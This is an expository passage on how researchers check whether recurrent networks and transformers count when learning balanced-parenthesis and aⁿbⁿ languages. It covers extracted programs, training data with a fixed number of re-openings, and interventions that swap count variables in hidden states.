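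The program for balanced parentheses with a depth limit of 4 is short enough to check by hand. At each position, it calculates what share of the symbols so far are a's, b's and start markers. There is always one start marker, so comparing the other shares with its share reveals how many more a's than b's there are. The program permits another a if this difference is below 4, a b if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is zero.

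These rules give the right set of symbols after any valid beginning, but they can fail after an invalid one. For example, the program would mark the second b in abba as forbidden but keep no record of this. After the final a, the numbers of a's and b's are equal, so the program would allow the string to end. All the test inputs were valid strings, so the match score doesn't show whether the transformer makes the same mistake.

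The pruning used strings of up to 150 symbols, so the match score is evidence that one program covers this whole range. Testing whether the program still matches beyond 150 symbols would require longer strings. When the researchers fitted programs to the training lengths alone, they also obtained programs for some transformers that failed on longer strings, but those programs do not necessarily reproduce the transformers' failures.

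### How many examples of a re-opening does a network need?

If a network fails on aababb, a few re-openings in its training data might have been enough for it to succeed. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, explain why simply comparing networks trained on different data can give the wrong answer. A source that produces more re-openings may also produce longer or deeper strings, which could be the cause of any improvement or decline.

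The training data come from finite automata with a probability on each transition. One of these automata produces either a run of a's or a string that requires tracking whether the number of b's is odd or even. Changing the branch probabilities changes the number of examples of each kind, but also the average string length.

One method fixes the number of times a chosen transition occurs in the whole data set. It replaces each transition's probability with a list whose position k holds the probability of having used the chosen transition k times. Using the chosen transition moves the probability one place along the list, while using any other transition leaves it in place. Sampling from position N then gives data with exactly N occurrences, whatever the automaton's original probabilities.

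Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on such data and measured how far their predictions were from the automaton's. On the part that required tracking parity, the transformer's error levelled off as the number of examples grew, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. In an experiment with many random automata, the ordinary comparison reversed the trend, because automata that rarely used a transition also differed in other ways.

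The study did not include aⁿbⁿ or extracted rules, and it measured performance on the source that generated the training data. Its method could still be useful here because a finite automaton can generate balanced strings with a depth limit. If the automaton has separate states before and after the first b, one can mark the transitions that are re-openings. One could then train networks on data with exactly 0, 10 or 100 re-openings, keeping the automaton's probabilities the same, and test each network on aababb. The results would show how the training data affect what networks learn. To check a rule extracted from one of these networks, one would still need to compare the rule's answers with the network's.

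### Changing the count inside the network

One can also test a rule by changing the hidden state instead of the input. If the network stores the depth under the rule, changing the stored depth should change the number of b's the network predicts.

Replacing only the part of an SRN's hidden state that supposedly holds the count is a more demanding test than replacing the whole state. After aaabb, for example, one b remains. Replacing just the count with the one from aaaa should make the network predict four more b's, while it still predicts that no a can follow. Copying the whole state after aaa into the same network after aaaaaaa would prove little, because everything the network does next depends on that state, so it must continue as it would after aaa.

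Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested GRUs, LSTMs and transformers this way. In their task, the network reads 1 to 20 objects and then a trigger symbol, and must produce the same number of responses and an end marker. In one version this amounts to aⁿTbⁿ, where T is the trigger. They left n = 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of the training data, which tests the networks on unseen values within the familiar range. The networks they analysed were more than 99% accurate.

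They compared the networks with three simple programs. One keeps a single count that goes up during the objects and down during the responses. Another keeps two counts that both go up, and stops when they are equal. The last keeps no running count. At every step it goes through all the symbols so far, adding 1 for each object and subtracting 1 for each response, and it stops when the total is zero. To find a program's variables in a network, they search for a rotation Q of the hidden state that puts each variable in its own coordinates. They then combine two hidden states:

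h_new = Q⁻¹((I − D) Q h_target + D Q h_source)

Here I is the identity matrix, and D selects the coordinates of one variable, such as the count. The new state takes its count from the source and everything else from the target. The test succeeds if the network then responds as the program would after the same exchange.

Grant and colleagues found that the recurrent networks had a single count that rose before the trigger and fell after it. The match with the program was sometimes very close, sometimes approximate and sometimes absent, depending on the architecture, the number of hidden units and small changes to the task. They describe the count as graded, meaning it behaves more like a point on a continuous scale than a whole number. This fits the drifting counts that other researchers found in LSTMs and GRUs.

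Shallow transformers instead solved the task by recalculating the total from all the previous symbols at every step. They keep no running count, so changing the total at one step should not affect the totals at later steps.

A successful exchange does not rule out every other program. Suppose a network stores the number of objects and the number of responses separately. The difference between them is also a direction in its hidden state, and changing it would alter the number of remaining responses just as changing a single count would. One also has to test the two-count program by trying to change each count separately, which should be possible in this network. Grant and colleagues also extended their method from rotations to more general linear maps, which can find variables that a rotation misses. The more freedom the search has, the more important it is to check the result on exchanges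 not used to fit the map.

A failed exchange is also ambiguous, because the network might still count correctly. In an oscillating SRN, one hidden unit carries most of the count during the a's and the other during the b's, so a single set of coordinates may not work for both halves of the string. The failure would then be evidence against this way of locating the count.

Exchanging counts between 1 and 20 also cannot show that the network would count to 21. Artificially setting the count higher might create a state that no input ever produces. These experiments do not test re-openings either, because no object ever follows the trigger. Testing them would require changing the count and then adding another a. For instance, one could set the count to 5 after aab, feed in an a, and see whether the network predicts six b's.
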